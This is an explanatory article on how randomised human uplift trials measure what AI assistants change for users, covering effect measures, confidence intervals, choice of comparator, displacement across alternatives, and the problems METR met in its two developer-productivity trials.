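# Human-Subject Studies of AI Assistants: Measuring Benefit and Risk Against a World Without Them

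## What a study with people measures that a test of the model cannot

An AI assistant is a system built on a large language model (a program trained on text to produce text in reply) that a person consults in conversation or within their working tools. A human uplift study measures how access to an AI system changes what people achieve, relative to a comparison group. Most of these studies are randomised trials, which assign people to conditions by chance. Benchmarks, the more common way of evaluating a model, instead measure how well the model performs a fixed set of tasks alone.

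Benchmark scores are a poor guide to what users achieve. An Oxford trial with 1,298 people found that models did well on medical scenarios by themselves, but people using them did not. *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) measured a similar gap question by question. The study tested two models released in 2024, GPT-4o and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8b, on 396 multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning from a widely used benchmark. Paid online participants answered some questions unaided and others after a conversation with one of the models. In mathematics, people using GPT-4o did better than people working alone but worse than GPT-4o alone. Across all subjects, the gap between the two models was 25 percentage points when they answered by themselves. Among users, it was 9 points if people went straight to the model and 5 if they first tried the question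 on their own. Anyone comparing the two models by benchmark score would have overestimated the practical difference three- to fivefold.

The model's accuracy on a question was also a poor predictor of how much a user would gain from using the model, with a correlation of about 0.26. Chang and colleagues attribute the divergence to two habits with opposite effects. Users leave out parts of the question or phrase it ambiguously, but they also sometimes catch the model's mistakes, and the weaker model made more of them. Both models are old and exam questions cover only a small part of life, so these numbers will not carry over to current assistants, but the mechanism probably will because users still decide what to type and what to believe.

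### Two outcomes, one of them unseen

Take one person and one task. Write Y(with) for the outcome if the person has the assistant and Y(without) for the outcome if the same person, at the same moment, does not. The effect of the assistant on that person is

Y(with) − Y(without).

If the outcome is 1 for a correct decision and 0 for a wrong one, the assistant's effect on a person can be +1, 0 or −1. An effect of −1 means the person would have been right alone, but the assistant's answer misled them.

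Nobody can observe the difference an assistant makes to one person, because the person either has the assistant or does not, so one of the two outcomes is always counterfactual. Testing the same person both ways helps less than it seems to, since the first attempt changes the second. Chang and colleagues collected unaided and then aided answers from the same people in one condition, but had people in another go directly to the model, because they suspected that a prior attempt would change how people used it.

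Comparing people who chose to use an assistant with people who did not is worse still. The observed difference between those groups is the sum of two quantities:

(average effect on the users) + (average Y(without) among users − average Y(without) among non-users).

The second bracket is selection bias. If keen and able people adopt assistants first, this bias is positive, and the estimated benefit of the assistant includes the effect of their ability.

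Random assignment removes this term. A coin toss doesn't depend on anyone's skill or motivation, so the people assigned to each arm (one of the groups in a trial) have, on average, the same Y(with) and the same Y(without). The mean outcome in the assistant arm therefore estimates the average Y(with) for everyone in the trial, and the mean in the other arm estimates the average Y(without). The difference between them is an unbiased estimate of the average effect. This also assumes that one participant's assignment does not affect another's outcome, and that "the assistant" is the same treatment for everyone who receives it. *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which draws on interviews with 16 practitioners, describes how models that change during a study and AI tools built into everyday software make both assumptions harder to meet.

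### A worked example

In a hypothetical study, investigators randomly assign 100 adults to use an AI assistant and 100 to use ordinary web search. Each participant reads a description of an illness and chooses what care the sick person needs. The endpoint, or the outcome the study measures, is whether the participant chooses correctly.

| Arm | Correct | Wrong | Share correct | Odds of being correct |
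|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | 60 | 40 | 60% | 60/40 = 1.5 |
| Web search | 50 | 50 | 50% | 50/50 = 1.0 |

The risk difference is the gap between the two shares of correct decisions, 60% − 50% = 10 percentage points, or ten more correct decisions for every hundred people offered the assistant. The word "risk" comes from medical usage, but the arithmetic is the same for good outcomes. The odds ratio divides one set of odds by the other, which gives 1.5 / 1.0 = 1.5, but people with the assistant were only 1.2 times as likely to be right (60% / 50%).

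The gap between an odds ratio and a ratio of probabilities grows with the size of the effect. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a randomised trial of 68 students. Those with a language model named the correct top diagnosis 77.5% of the time, against 32.4% in the control group. The adjusted odds ratio was 7.0, but the students with the model were only about 2.4 times as likely to be right. The risk difference of 45 percentage points is easier to use when deciding whether an assistant is worth having.

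An average also doesn't show who gained. In the invented example, the totals for the two arms would be the same whether the assistant helped ten people in a hundred and hurt none, or helped fifty and misled forty.

How far might chance account for the 10 points? The standard error of the difference is

√(0.6 × 0.4 / 100 + 0.5 × 0.5 / 100) = 0.07,

or 7 points, and the 95% confidence interval is 10 ± 1.96 × 7, which runs from about −4 to +24 points. The corresponding interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.86 to 2.63. A confidence interval is the range of effect sizes reasonably compatible with the data. More exactly, as McKinney, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare*, put it, if investigators repeated the study many times in the same way, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true value.

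This interval includes zero, and the p-value (the probability of a difference at least this large if the assistant had no effect) is about 0.15, so the result is not significant at the usual threshold of 0.05. A true gain of 20 points would fit these data about as well as a true gain of zero, so the result does not show that the assistant made no difference, though many readers interpret such results that way. The trial does provide evidence against a loss much greater than 4 points or a gain much greater than 24.

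To support a claim of no meaningful difference, investigators have to decide beforehand how small an effect must be to count as negligible, then show that the plausible effects lie within those limits. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, recommend this procedure, called equivalence testing, for any claim that a model is safe. With limits of 5 points either way, the invented trial fails the test by a wide margin. Significance tests can also mislead, because a trivial difference can be statistically significant in a very large sample, as McKinney and colleagues stress.

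The invented trial is too small. Statistical power is the probability that a study detects an effect of a given size if that effect exists. If the true shares were 60% and 50%, a trial with 100 people in each arm would have a power of only about 30%. With 1,000 in each arm, the power would be close to 100%, and the same observed shares would give an interval for the difference of roughly 6 to 14 points. Small trials are common in this field. The studies discussed in the interviews by Paskov and colleagues had a median of 110 participants.

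Suppose that 20 of the 100 people in the assistant arm never open the assistant. Intention-to-treat analysis still counts them in that arm. Dropping them would make the arms less comparable, because they may be the people who already knew the answer, and the web-search arm would still include such people. Intention-to-treat analysis estimates the effect of offering the assistant, and the offer is usually what a hospital or an employer controls. If the offer alone did nothing for the 20, and nobody in the web-search arm used an assistant, a 10-point difference between the arms implies an effect of 10 / 0.8 = 12.5 points on those who would use the assistant if offered it.

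### Three kinds of validity

Everything so far concerns chance and arithmetic. A precise estimate can still mislead, and researchers group the ways this happens into three categories taken from the social sciences.

Construct validity is the match between what a study measures and what it claims to measure. In the invented trial, how people choose care for a person described on paper may not reflect their judgement when their own child has a fever. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a proposed standard for such trials, gives the simpler example of a study that claims to measure writing quality but counts words. It also describes a problem specific to AI. A programming test that measures syntax, logic and debugging skills when people work alone may measure little more than whether they finished when they have an assistant. Scores from the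 two arms would then measure different skills, even though they are on the same scale.

Internal validity is the degree to which access to the assistant, and nothing else, explains the difference between the arms. Randomisation secures it at the start, but a careless trial can lose it afterwards. For example, the group with the assistant might also get a better screen layout or an hour of training, or more people might drop out of one arm than the other. Contamination, which occurs when people assigned to work without an AI assistant use one anyway, makes the arms more alike and tends to hide any effect.

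External validity is how far a result extends to other people, tasks, settings and systems. A result from students may not hold for practising doctors, and even a well-run trial of one model version shows only how that version performed with the people who took part.

Strength on one of these does not make up for weakness on another. A trial with flawless randomisation can establish what caused an outcome, but the finding is not useful if the endpoint was badly chosen.

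### The word "uplift"

Much of the vocabulary of these studies comes from work on misuse. In *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations*, published in February 2024, the AI Safety Institute, a British government body, listed "human uplift evaluations" among its methods. It defined them as assessments of how bad actors might use advanced AI for harmful tasks, compared with existing tools such as internet search. It also noted that language models are often wrong and may even degrade a novice's capability, a result that the term "uplift" does not suggest.

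Paskov and colleagues use "human uplift study" more broadly, for any study of this design that measures the effect of an AI system on human performance. They call the term an emerging consensus but also a misnomer, since some studies find no improvement. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* goes further and avoids it as a primary label, arguing that a word that presupposes improvement biases how people design, analyse and report their trials. It prefers "treatment effect", which covers a change in either direction. The objection is sound, but the older phrase is probably too well established to replace, and a study that uses it can still report a negative effect.

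"Uplift" has different meanings in different fields. In productivity research, it is a gain in output or quality, normally averaged over typical users, so more is better. Safety researchers often use it to mean the harm a determined person could do with an AI system beyond what conventional tools allow, and they worry about the worst case more than the average. In marketing analytics, the word has an unrelated use in "uplift modelling", which predicts which individuals will respond to an intervention.

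Vaccaro and colleagues express uplift in the safety sense as a ratio, U, which is the performance of people with AI divided by the performance of people without it. In the invented trial, U = 60/50 = 1.2. They also test the AI alone, to separate uplift from synergy, where a person and a model together outperform either one alone. On the mathematics questions in *ChatBench*, people using GPT-4o showed uplift but not synergy.

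The ratio U is easy to grasp, and Vaccaro and colleagues recommend it partly because it has no units and so allows comparison across tasks. It is less useful for such comparisons when the outcome is a success rate, because U then depends heavily on how often people succeed unaided. If half of them do, U cannot exceed 2, whatever the assistant does. The paper's example of a threshold for concern, U ≥ 5, can be reached only if the unaided success rate is 20% or lower.

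If no unaided person succeeds, U becomes infinite, which they treat as a sign of a wholly new capability. In the rheumatology trial, 85.3% of students with the model correctly diagnosed one case, an inflammation of the blood vessels, while none of the 34 students without it did. U is infinite for that case, but zero successes among 34 people is compatible with a true success rate close to one in ten. The ratio is therefore safer to read alongside the two success rates used to calculate it.

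### A proposed standard for such trials

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* is the most detailed attempt so far to say what a good study of this kind requires. Its five principles are the three validities above; statistical conclusion validity, which is whether the statistical evidence is strong enough to support the claim; and a single principle of transparency, repeatability and verification. The paper derives 33 guidelines from these principles, each with a rationale, practical steps and the phase of research to which it applies.

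Many of the guidelines concern decisions investigators should make before they see any data. They should register the protocol publicly, name a single primary outcome, write down how they expect the assistant to help and how it might fail, and measure participants' skill and familiarity with AI before randomising them. During the trial, both arms should have the same interface apart from the AI features, logs should record who used what, and graders should not know which arm produced the work. The primary analysis should be by intention to treat. The guidelines also ask investigators to give equal attention to harms in both arms, including over-reliance and loss of skill, and to disclose any support from the company whose product they are testing.

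The proposal offers a template sentence for reporting results, with slots for the population, the AI access, the estimated change and its interval, the comparison, and the period. Claims that don't fit the template are usually too strong. The result of the invented trial would read: "Among adults judging written descriptions of illness, assignment to the assistant changed the share of correct decisions by an estimated 10 percentage points (95% confidence interval −4 to 24), compared with web search, in one session."

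The most contestable guideline sets the significance threshold for novel claims at 0.005 instead of 0.05, because early false positives would set bad precedents in a young field. In safety work, Vaccaro and colleagues consider overlooking a dangerous model worse than a false alarm, so they keep the threshold at 0.05, ask for at least 95% power and advise leniency in correcting for multiple tests. With the sample size fixed, moving to 0.005 in the invented trial would cut the chance of detecting a true 10-point effect from about 30% to about 8%. A strict threshold suits a company's claim that its assistant helps people, but in a study of whether an assistant helps people do harm, it would make a missed danger more likely unless the trial were much larger.

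According to the paper, nobody has yet tested whether following the guidelines improves research, and experts should review them before anyone relies on them for policy. One entry in the catalogue of threats needs correcting. It says that AI's apparent benefit is inflated if the weakest members of the control group drop out, but losing them would raise the control group's average and make the benefit look smaller.

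## Choosing what the assistant is compared with

A result means little until the reader knows the comparator, which is what the comparison group gets or uses in place of the assistant. The invented trial compared an assistant with web search and found a gain of 10 points. If the 100 people in the comparison group had phoned a nurse instead, and 70 had chosen correctly, the same 60 correct decisions in the assistant arm would have been a loss of 10 points.

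Comparators vary widely. Among the studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with practitioners, some allowed the comparison group only basic internet search, while others gave it human experts or different software. One interviewee pointed out that control groups always have some technology. Before Copilot, an AI tool that writes code, programmers already had editors that completed lines for them, so a trial of Copilot measures its advantage over those editors.

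### No help, ordinary help and usual care

Comparing the assistant with nothing shows whether it is better than no help. That matters for people who would otherwise go without, but it is the easiest test to pass, because anything that makes people think about a problem for 20 minutes may beat nothing. Participants also know whether they have an assistant, so part of the gain may come from expecting it to work. A waiting list, a common comparator in trials of therapy chatbots, has the same weaknesses. In addition, people on the list may put off other steps because they know help is coming.

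The bias can also go in the opposite direction. People assigned to do nothing often search the web or ask a friend. If the investigators don't record this, the assistant will look less useful than it would be to someone who had no alternative.

Letting the comparison group use whatever they normally use shows what offering an assistant would change for people like them. This is usually the most relevant comparison for a product open to the public. However, what people normally use is a mix that varies from place to place and year to year. People may also behave differently in a study. A paid participant might search more patiently than a parent whose child has a fever at night, which would understate the assistant's value. Or the participant might stop at the first result because nothing is at stake, which would exaggerate it.

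Many investigators therefore compare the assistant only with web search, as in misuse studies where the control group has only the internet. But many search engines now put AI-generated summaries among their results, according to a March 2026 poll report by KFF, an American health policy research organisation. Unless investigators block these summaries, a trial of an assistant against web search partly compares one AI with another.

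"Usual professional care" can describe two different designs. In one, both groups get the care and one also gets the assistant, so the trial measures what the assistant adds. In the other, the assistant replaces some of the care and has to match it. The standard of the usual care affects the result in both designs. A diet chatbot has much less room to help in a clinic where every patient sees a dietitian than in a short-staffed one, so a trial in one clinic is a poor guide to the chatbot's effect in the other.

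### A plainer or earlier AI

Developers often compare a new assistant with a plainer or earlier one, which shows whether a particular design or version adds anything. Because both groups get a chatbot, their expectations also differ less. The comparison cannot show whether either chatbot is better than none.

A trial at Google shows how much the choice of comparison limits a study's conclusion. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (Tan, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) tested a chatbot that helps people prepare for a medical appointment. All three arms used Gemini 2.5 Flash and the same screen in the Google Health app, and differed only in the hidden instructions to the model. Two arms had a guided chatbot that asked about the coming visit, explained what was likely to happen and suggested questions for the clinician. One of these gave standard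 replies and the other gave concise ones. The control chatbot had minimal instructions, mainly to answer health questions without giving medical advice. The researchers intended it to approximate what an average user gets without special prompting.

In a survey right after the conversation, 73.8% of respondents in the guided arms felt prepared for their visit, compared with 57.0% in the control arm. The arms had 381 and 79 responses respectively, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference is about 5 to 29 points. Three doctors who did not know the study's design rated a sample of completed conversations. They judged 67.2% of the guided ones comprehensive, compared with 50.6% of the others, and found no significant difference in safety.

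The trial supports a claim about instructions, that people felt better prepared after a structured conversation than after an open-ended one with the same model. The paper also concludes that chatbots can help patients prepare for visits, but the trial cannot establish that because everyone in it had a chatbot. The control group might have felt just as ready after ten minutes with a pencil and paper. Tan and colleagues describe ready-made lists of questions for patients as an effective older method. A fourth arm using such a list would have been inexpensive and a demanding test of the chatbots.

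The control chatbot was also an imperfect stand-in for the chatbots people already use. It kept a structured summary for the visit and updated it at every turn, which an ordinary chatbot would not do unasked. But the ban on medical advice may have made it less useful than an ordinary chatbot.

A further problem is that the analysis covers only 802 of the 5,960 people randomised, 1,656 of whom started. After randomisation, the researchers dropped conversations that were empty, were unrelated to health, began elsewhere in the app or came from ineligible people. These exclusions removed 63% of the control arm's conversations and 54% of the guided arms', so the remaining groups may differ in ways that random assignment would have prevented. For example, 35% of the guided conversations concerned a specialist appointment, against 23% in the control arm. The difference in feeling prepared remained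 after adjustment for this and other characteristics, but adjustment cannot account for unrecorded differences.

It is unknown whether the preparation affected the appointments. In a survey two weeks later, only 59 people reported that they had seen a clinician, and similar shares of the two groups (72% and 69%) had raised the topics they prepared.

In a pilot trial at three South Korean hospitals, Hwang and Lee (2026) randomly assigned 45 dialysis patients to standard care without a chatbot, a general chatbot or a personalised one. Both chatbots ran on GPT-4o and drew on the same medical information, but the personalised one also used the patient's own clinical data. The main outcome was the change over four weeks in how much information patients felt they needed about medication, diet and diagnosis, rated on five-point scales.

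The 42 people who finished were divided equally among the three arms. For both medication and diet, the personalised chatbot's users ended with lower needs than the general chatbot's users (2.93 against 3.86), a difference of 0.86 standard deviations (confidence interval 0.08 to 1.63). The personalised chatbot's advantage over standard care was smaller, at 0.64 standard deviations for medication and 0.54 for diet, and both confidence intervals included zero.

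Taken at face value, these figures show that the general chatbot did slightly worse than standard care, which accounts for part of the personalised chatbot's lead over it. With 14 people in each arm, that difference could easily be chance. Still, a trial with only the two chatbot arms would have reported a large and significant effect, and many readers would have concluded that the personalised chatbot improves on ordinary care. The results from the standard-care arm leave that question open. A trial of this size would detect a true difference of 0.6 standard deviations only about one time in three, and Hwang and Lee estimate that a confirmatory trial needs 50 to 55 people per group.

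### A human professional, and the AI by itself

Comparing the assistant with a human professional shows whether it could take the professional's place, but the format of the trial can decide the outcome. Written cases favour a chatbot, because a doctor who types answers cannot examine the patient or notice a hesitation, while the chatbot loses nothing. However, comparing the assistant with an excellent doctor will understate its benefit to people who have no doctor to call.

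McKinney and colleagues list three common comparisons in medical trials: physicians against a model, physicians with a model against physicians without one, and a model alone against a model with a physician. A full comparison includes the person alone, the AI alone and the person with the AI, but each of these trial comparisons leaves out one of the three. The missing condition can change what a reader should do about the result, as the example of two hypothetical assistants shows.

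| Condition | Correct with assistant A | Correct with assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 50% | 50% |
| AI alone | 80% | 55% |
| Person with AI | 60% | 60% |

A trial comparing people with and without the AI would show a gain of 10 points for both assistants. With assistant A, people miss most of the model's potential benefit, so a better interface or some user training might add as much as 20 points. With assistant B, the person and the model together do better than either alone, and removing the person would lower the score by 5 points. Further gains with B would have to come from a better model or from people contributing more.

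The AI-alone condition needs careful interpretation because somebody has to write the prompt. Researchers who give the model a complete case description have already decided which facts matter. People at home have no researcher to do this, so the model's solo score in such studies helps to locate a problem but does not describe a real alternative for any user. In work such as sorting incoming letters, however, a computer can receive the whole input directly, so an organisation could choose to leave the person out. The comparison is directly relevant to that choice.

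### The effect of releasing an assistant

One comparator is enough if everybody would otherwise have done the same thing. When a company releases an assistant to the public, some users give up a web search, some give up a call to a nurse, and some would have done nothing. The average effect on users is a weighted sum over these alternatives:

effect of release = Σₖ sₖ × (Y(assistant) − Y(k)).

Here k is an alternative, sₖ is the share of users who would otherwise have used it, Y(k) is their average outcome with it, and Y(assistant) is their average outcome with the assistant.

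Suppose people choose the right level of care 44% of the time with an assistant, 43% with web search, 60% with a nurse line and 30% with no help. The table applies these invented figures to two communities that differ only in what people did before they had the assistant.

| Alternative | Assistant minus alternative (points) | Share in community 1 | Contribution (points) | Share in community 2 | Contribution (points) |
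|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | +1 | 60% | +0.6 | 50% | +0.5 |
| Nurse line | −16 | 15% | −2.4 | 30% | −4.8 |
| Nothing | +14 | 25% | +3.5 | 20% | +2.8 |
| **All users** | | | **+1.7** | | **−1.5** |

The same assistant increases correct decisions by 1.7 per hundred users in the first community and reduces them by 1.5 per hundred in the second. Three flawless trials, each with a different comparator, would have measured effects of +14, +1 and −16 points, and none of these estimates would have predicted either result.

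The total effect falls by 1.5 points for every five users in a hundred who turn out to have used the assistant in place of the nurse line rather than in place of "nothing". If the web-search share stays at 60%, it turns negative once the nurse line's share passes about 21%. An error of a few points in a survey of habits could therefore matter more than an error of the same size in the trial.

The example makes three simplifying assumptions. First, it assumes that everyone does equally well with the assistant, although people who would otherwise have done nothing may also be worse at describing symptoms. If that group chose correctly only 35% of the time with the assistant, the effect in the first community would fall from +1.7 to about −0.6. Second, it assumes that the assistant fully replaces the alternative. If half of the nurse line's callers in the first community used the assistant,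 then phoned anyway and did as well as they would have without the assistant, the effect would rise to +2.9. Third, it assumes that the alternatives stay fixed. If a health service closed its nurse line because fewer people called, outcomes would also change for people who never wanted to use a chatbot.

### What people would otherwise do

Surveys give some idea of the shares, but none provides the numbers needed for the formula. In KFF's March poll of 1,343 American adults, 32% had used AI chatbots for health information or advice in the past year, compared with 80% who had turned to a health professional and 68% who had used a search engine. These groups overlap heavily, so many people must be using chatbots in addition to other sources.

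Among adults who had used AI for physical health, 58% told KFF they later followed up with a doctor or other provider, and 42% of those who had used it for mental health said they followed up with a mental health professional. KFF did not ask what people would have done without the chatbot, so these figures don't show how many visits it replaced or prompted. Someone who asks about a sore elbow may never have planned to see a doctor, and some of those who did go may have gone because the chatbot told them to.

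The reasons people gave for turning to AI are closer to the information the formula requires. Among users, 19% cited being unable to afford a provider as a major reason, and 18% cited having no regular provider or being unable to get an appointment. These shares were 29% and 38% among users under 30, compared with 12% and 6% among those aged 50 or over. A doctor was therefore probably not the realistic alternative for many younger users, though web search may have been. An assistant that does better than web search but worse than a doctor could easily help younger users more than older ones.

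The polling company Gallup and West Health, a group of American non-profit organisations, asked people directly about what they would have done without AI. Their question, *Avoided healthcare visit due to AI-generated healthcare information (last 30 days)*, was whether information or advice from AI had led respondents not to see a provider "you otherwise would have seen". Raynes and Maese report in *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits* that 14% of people who had used AI for health in the past 30 days said yes. Many more had used it for their own research before a visit (59%) or after one (56%), and 16% had used it because they could not access a provider.

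The 14% is the best of these figures for estimating displacement, but it cannot serve directly as the formula's share for professional care. It counts people who skipped at least one visit in a month, and someone who asked a chatbot twenty questions may have skipped only one. The survey also does not establish whether the visits were necessary. Raynes and Maese's projection of 14 million adults is inconsistent with their report that a quarter of adults have ever used AI for health, since 14% of that quarter is about 9 million people.

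In a June 2026 survey of 3,488 adults, Pew Research Center (2026) found that 29% of chatbot users had used one to help decide whether to see a doctor or other provider, and 43% had used one to get health information at little or no cost. In an earlier Pew survey, from October 2025, 66% of adults got health information from people with similar health problems and 22% got it from AI chatbots, according to Fierce Healthcare's *US adults still turn to providers for accurate health information*. Trials tend to overlook advice from people with similar health problems, but for many people it is a realistic comparator.

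All of these answers rely on people's accounts of their own behaviour, and the skipped-visit question also requires them to imagine a month without AI. Investigators can get better answers by asking trial participants, before randomisation, what they would do if the study did not exist. A phased launch would be better still, because researchers could use people's behaviour to measure displacement. If a company releases an assistant region by region, for reasons unrelated to its users, researchers can compare calls to nurse lines in regions that have it with calls in regions still waiting. One of the practitioners interviewed by Paskov and colleagues called such launches an underused opportunity, since companies often cannot give a new product to everyone at once.

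### Whether "no AI" is still the right baseline

By June 2026, 51% of American adults used AI chatbots, according to Pew Research Center, so many people who receive a new assistant already have another one. Researchers disagree about whether a comparison group without any AI is still realistic.

Much of the disagreement comes from confusing two quantities. The total effect is the outcome with the assistant minus the outcome if people had no AI. The marginal effect is the outcome with the assistant minus the outcome with whatever people use now, including other chatbots. The displacement formula gives either one, depending on whether other chatbots are among the alternatives. Suppose 70% of users in the first community already have a rival chatbot that also leads to 44% correct decisions, and the other 30% divide among web search, the nurse line and nothing as before. If the rival's users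 would divide the same way without AI, the total effect is still 1.7 points. The marginal effect is only 0.3 × 1.7, or about 0.5 points, because the rival's users would do equally well without this assistant.

Comparing the assistant with current tools makes a study more realistic. Paskov and colleagues warn that comparisons with an outdated baseline may no longer reflect real conditions. A group without AI can also be hard to recruit, because some people refuse to work without it. Those who agree may be out of practice at working without AI, and the trial would then measure their dependence on it together with its benefit.

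Yet a long series of marginal comparisons can miss a large change, which one of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees called the "boiling frog" problem. Suppose people without AI make 40% of decisions correctly, and each of four successive assistants adds one percentage point, reaching 44% with the fourth. A trial of the fourth assistant against the third would need about 38,500 people per arm for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Most trials would be far smaller and would show no significant change at any step. A trial of the fourth assistant against no AI would need only about 2,400 per arm and would probably detect the 4-point difference. The arithmetic is the same if each assistant adds a point of harm, and missing that increase could be much more serious.

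Most American adults don't regularly use AI for health information, so the claim that everyone now has AI also goes too far, at least for health. In a second poll, conducted in May 2026, KFF (2026) found that 71% used AI for this purpose only occasionally or never. The other 29% used it at least monthly, up from 17% in June 2024. The no-AI condition in a health trial therefore still resembles the ordinary situation of much of the public, though the rise in use suggests that this may not last.

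Which effect matters depends on the decision. The marginal effect matters to a hospital choosing between two assistants and to a company whose new model would enter a market full of similar ones. It also matters to a regulator deciding whether to withdraw a single product, since most users would switch to a rival. The total effect matters to a school system deciding whether to allow chatbots at all, and to a government that wants to know whether the technology as a whole has made people safer or less safe. The two effects are the same for someone who has never used a chatbot and would not otherwise start.

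A trial with three arms (no AI, the tools people already use, and the new assistant) can estimate both effects, though the marginal one will usually need far more participants. Paskov and colleagues distinguish a control, which is the comparison group inside a study, from a baseline, which is the reference point for judging the size of effects across studies and over time. If a three-arm trial is too expensive, investigators can give the control group today's tools and still relate the result to a fixed no-AI baseline from another trial, provided that the tasks and participants are similar. The practitioners in those interviews also suggested that researchers state which tool or way of working the AI displaces and, where feasible, agree on standard sets of controls and baselines for common settings.

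## Keeping a group that works without the assistant

The comparison group has to work without AI until the final result is measured. Some people assigned to it use a chatbot anyway, and others pick up tips from colleagues who have one. Keen AI users may refuse to join the study. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, ran into most of these problems in two trials with programmers that began six months apart in 2025.

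### METR's two trials

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports the first trial. METR paid 16 developers $150 an hour to work on large open-source projects they had contributed to for five years on average.

METR randomised tasks rather than people. Each developer listed real jobs, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then determined whether the developer could use AI on that job. When AI was allowed, developers could use any AI tool or none. Most used Cursor Pro, a code editor with a built-in assistant, with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, two Anthropic models of the time. On the other jobs, developers could not use generative AI but could still use search engines, some of which use AI in the background. Developers timed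 themselves and usually recorded their screens, so METR could check whether they kept to the rules.

The measure of the effect was

S = (average time with AI allowed / average time without AI) − 1,

so −50% would mean that tasks took half as long with AI. Before starting, the developers forecast a saving of 24%. Over 246 tasks, which averaged two hours each, they in fact took 19% longer when they could use AI, with a confidence interval from +2% to +39%. Afterwards they still believed that AI had saved them 20%. Economists and machine-learning experts whom METR asked for predictions had expected savings of 39% and 38%.

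Becker and colleagues found evidence for five of 20 possible explanations for the slowdown and against six, while the evidence on the other nine was mixed or absent. They warn against applying the result to other settings or later models. A reanalysis, *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study*, shows that a single trial leaves much uncertainty about the effect. If the effect varied from trial to trial as much as effects do in medicine and economics, the 95% credible interval (the Bayesian counterpart of a confidence interval) for repeat trials would run from 55% less time to 193% more. The same analysis estimates the probability of a slowdown at 66% to 79%.

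METR began the second trial in August 2025, with newer tools and a wider range of projects. It had 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimated that task time changed by −18% for the returning developers (confidence interval −38% to +9%) and −4% for the new ones (−15% to +9%). The estimates now point towards a saving, but both intervals include zero.

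In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) nevertheless call these data an unreliable signal of what AI does for developers. More developers than before had declined to take part because they did not want to do half of their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had kept some tasks out of the trial because they did not want to do them without AI. One said they avoided tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

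Suppose a developer has ten tasks that take equally long by hand, and AI saves 5% of the time on seven of them and 50% on the other three. AI then saves 18.5% overall. If the developer withholds those three tasks, even a flawless trial of the rest will measure a saving of only 5%. When people refuse to take part or withhold tasks before random assignment, the two conditions remain comparable, but the result applies only to the people and tasks that are left.

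METR concludes that its estimates are probably a lower bound on the time AI saves. That is plausible, but it depends on developers knowing roughly where AI helps them, and in the first trial they were wrong even about the direction of the effect. If their expectations were guesses, the tasks they withheld would be no different from the ones they submitted, so withholding them would cause no bias. But developers are unlikely to confuse 2 hours with 20, so the bias is probably real for the most extreme tasks and uncertain for the others.

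Unfinished tasks are a more serious problem because they arise after random assignment. Some developers were less likely to complete a task if they had to do it without AI, and one completed none of those tasks. For example, a developer might have ten no-AI tasks, nine that would take 2 hours and one that would take 12, for an average of 3 hours. If tasks with AI average 2.4 hours, AI saves 20%. But if the developer abandons the 12-hour task, the no-AI average falls to 2 hours and AI appears to add 20%.

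Other difficulties could bias the estimate in either direction. Developers running several AI agents (programs that carry out a task over many steps) often worked on something else while they waited, and found it hard to say how long any one task had taken. Counting all the waiting time would understate the time saved, while leaving out the time spent supervising the agents would overstate it. Some developers also said that the finished work differed in quality, for example in how many tests they wrote, and time saved by writing fewer tests is not a clear gain.

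Pay had also fallen, from $150 to $50 an hour. METR thinks that higher expectations of AI explain most of the refusals and withheld tasks, but pay and expectations both changed between the trials, so the data cannot separate their effects. A later survey, METR (2026), gives a rough idea of what keeping such a group might cost. It asked 349 technical workers, including engineers, researchers and founders, what they would sacrifice to keep their AI tools for one month, and the median answer was 29% of salary. METR regards this as weak evidence, partly because it had to use an AI model to estimate salaries. It also expects trials to become more expensive as working without AI takes relatively more effort.

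Based on conversations with participants, METR believes AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier. The second trial adds very little evidence for this, and the change from +19% to −18% is not a measured improvement of 37 points.

### Contamination and sharing

METR could watch recordings of its developers at work, but many investigators have less control. Paskov and colleagues, a team led from the research organisation RAND, heard about such problems when they interviewed practitioners in July and August 2025. They approached 53 people and interviewed the 16 who agreed, usually for about an hour. The interviewees described 16 studies, which ranged from fewer than 20 participants to nearly 5,000. Six concerned biology, and the rest included software, cybersecurity and medicine. Only one interviewee worked at an AI company, so the interviews provide little evidence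 about how companies run their own trials.

One practitioner expected cheating by the control group to be a much bigger problem in studies of AI assistants than in drug trials. A patient in a drug trial's control group usually can't get the drug, but anyone with an internet connection can open a chatbot. Contamination can also happen without cheating. In a trial in Kenya, a configuration error gave control clinicians access to the assistant.

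Contamination dilutes a benefit and a harm alike. In the simplest case,

observed effect = true effect × (share using AI in the assistant arm − share using AI in the comparison arm).

Suppose an assistant raises the share of correct decisions by 10 points among people who use it. If 80% of the assistant arm and 30% of the comparison arm use AI, the difference between the arms will be 10 × (0.8 − 0.3) = 5 points. The formula comes from grouping participants by whether they would use AI under each assignment.

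| Participants who would use AI | Share | Effect of assignment on their use | Contribution to the observed effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| In either arm | 30% | None | 0 |
| Only in the assistant arm | 50% | They use it instead of going without | 0.5 × 10 = 5 points |
| In neither arm | 20% | None | 0 |

Dividing the observed effect by the difference in use corrects for the dilution and gives 5 / (0.8 − 0.3) = 10 points. This is the effect only on the middle group, whose use the assignment changed. The trial cannot show how much AI helps the 30% who would use it regardless, and who may gain the most, because they use it in both arms.

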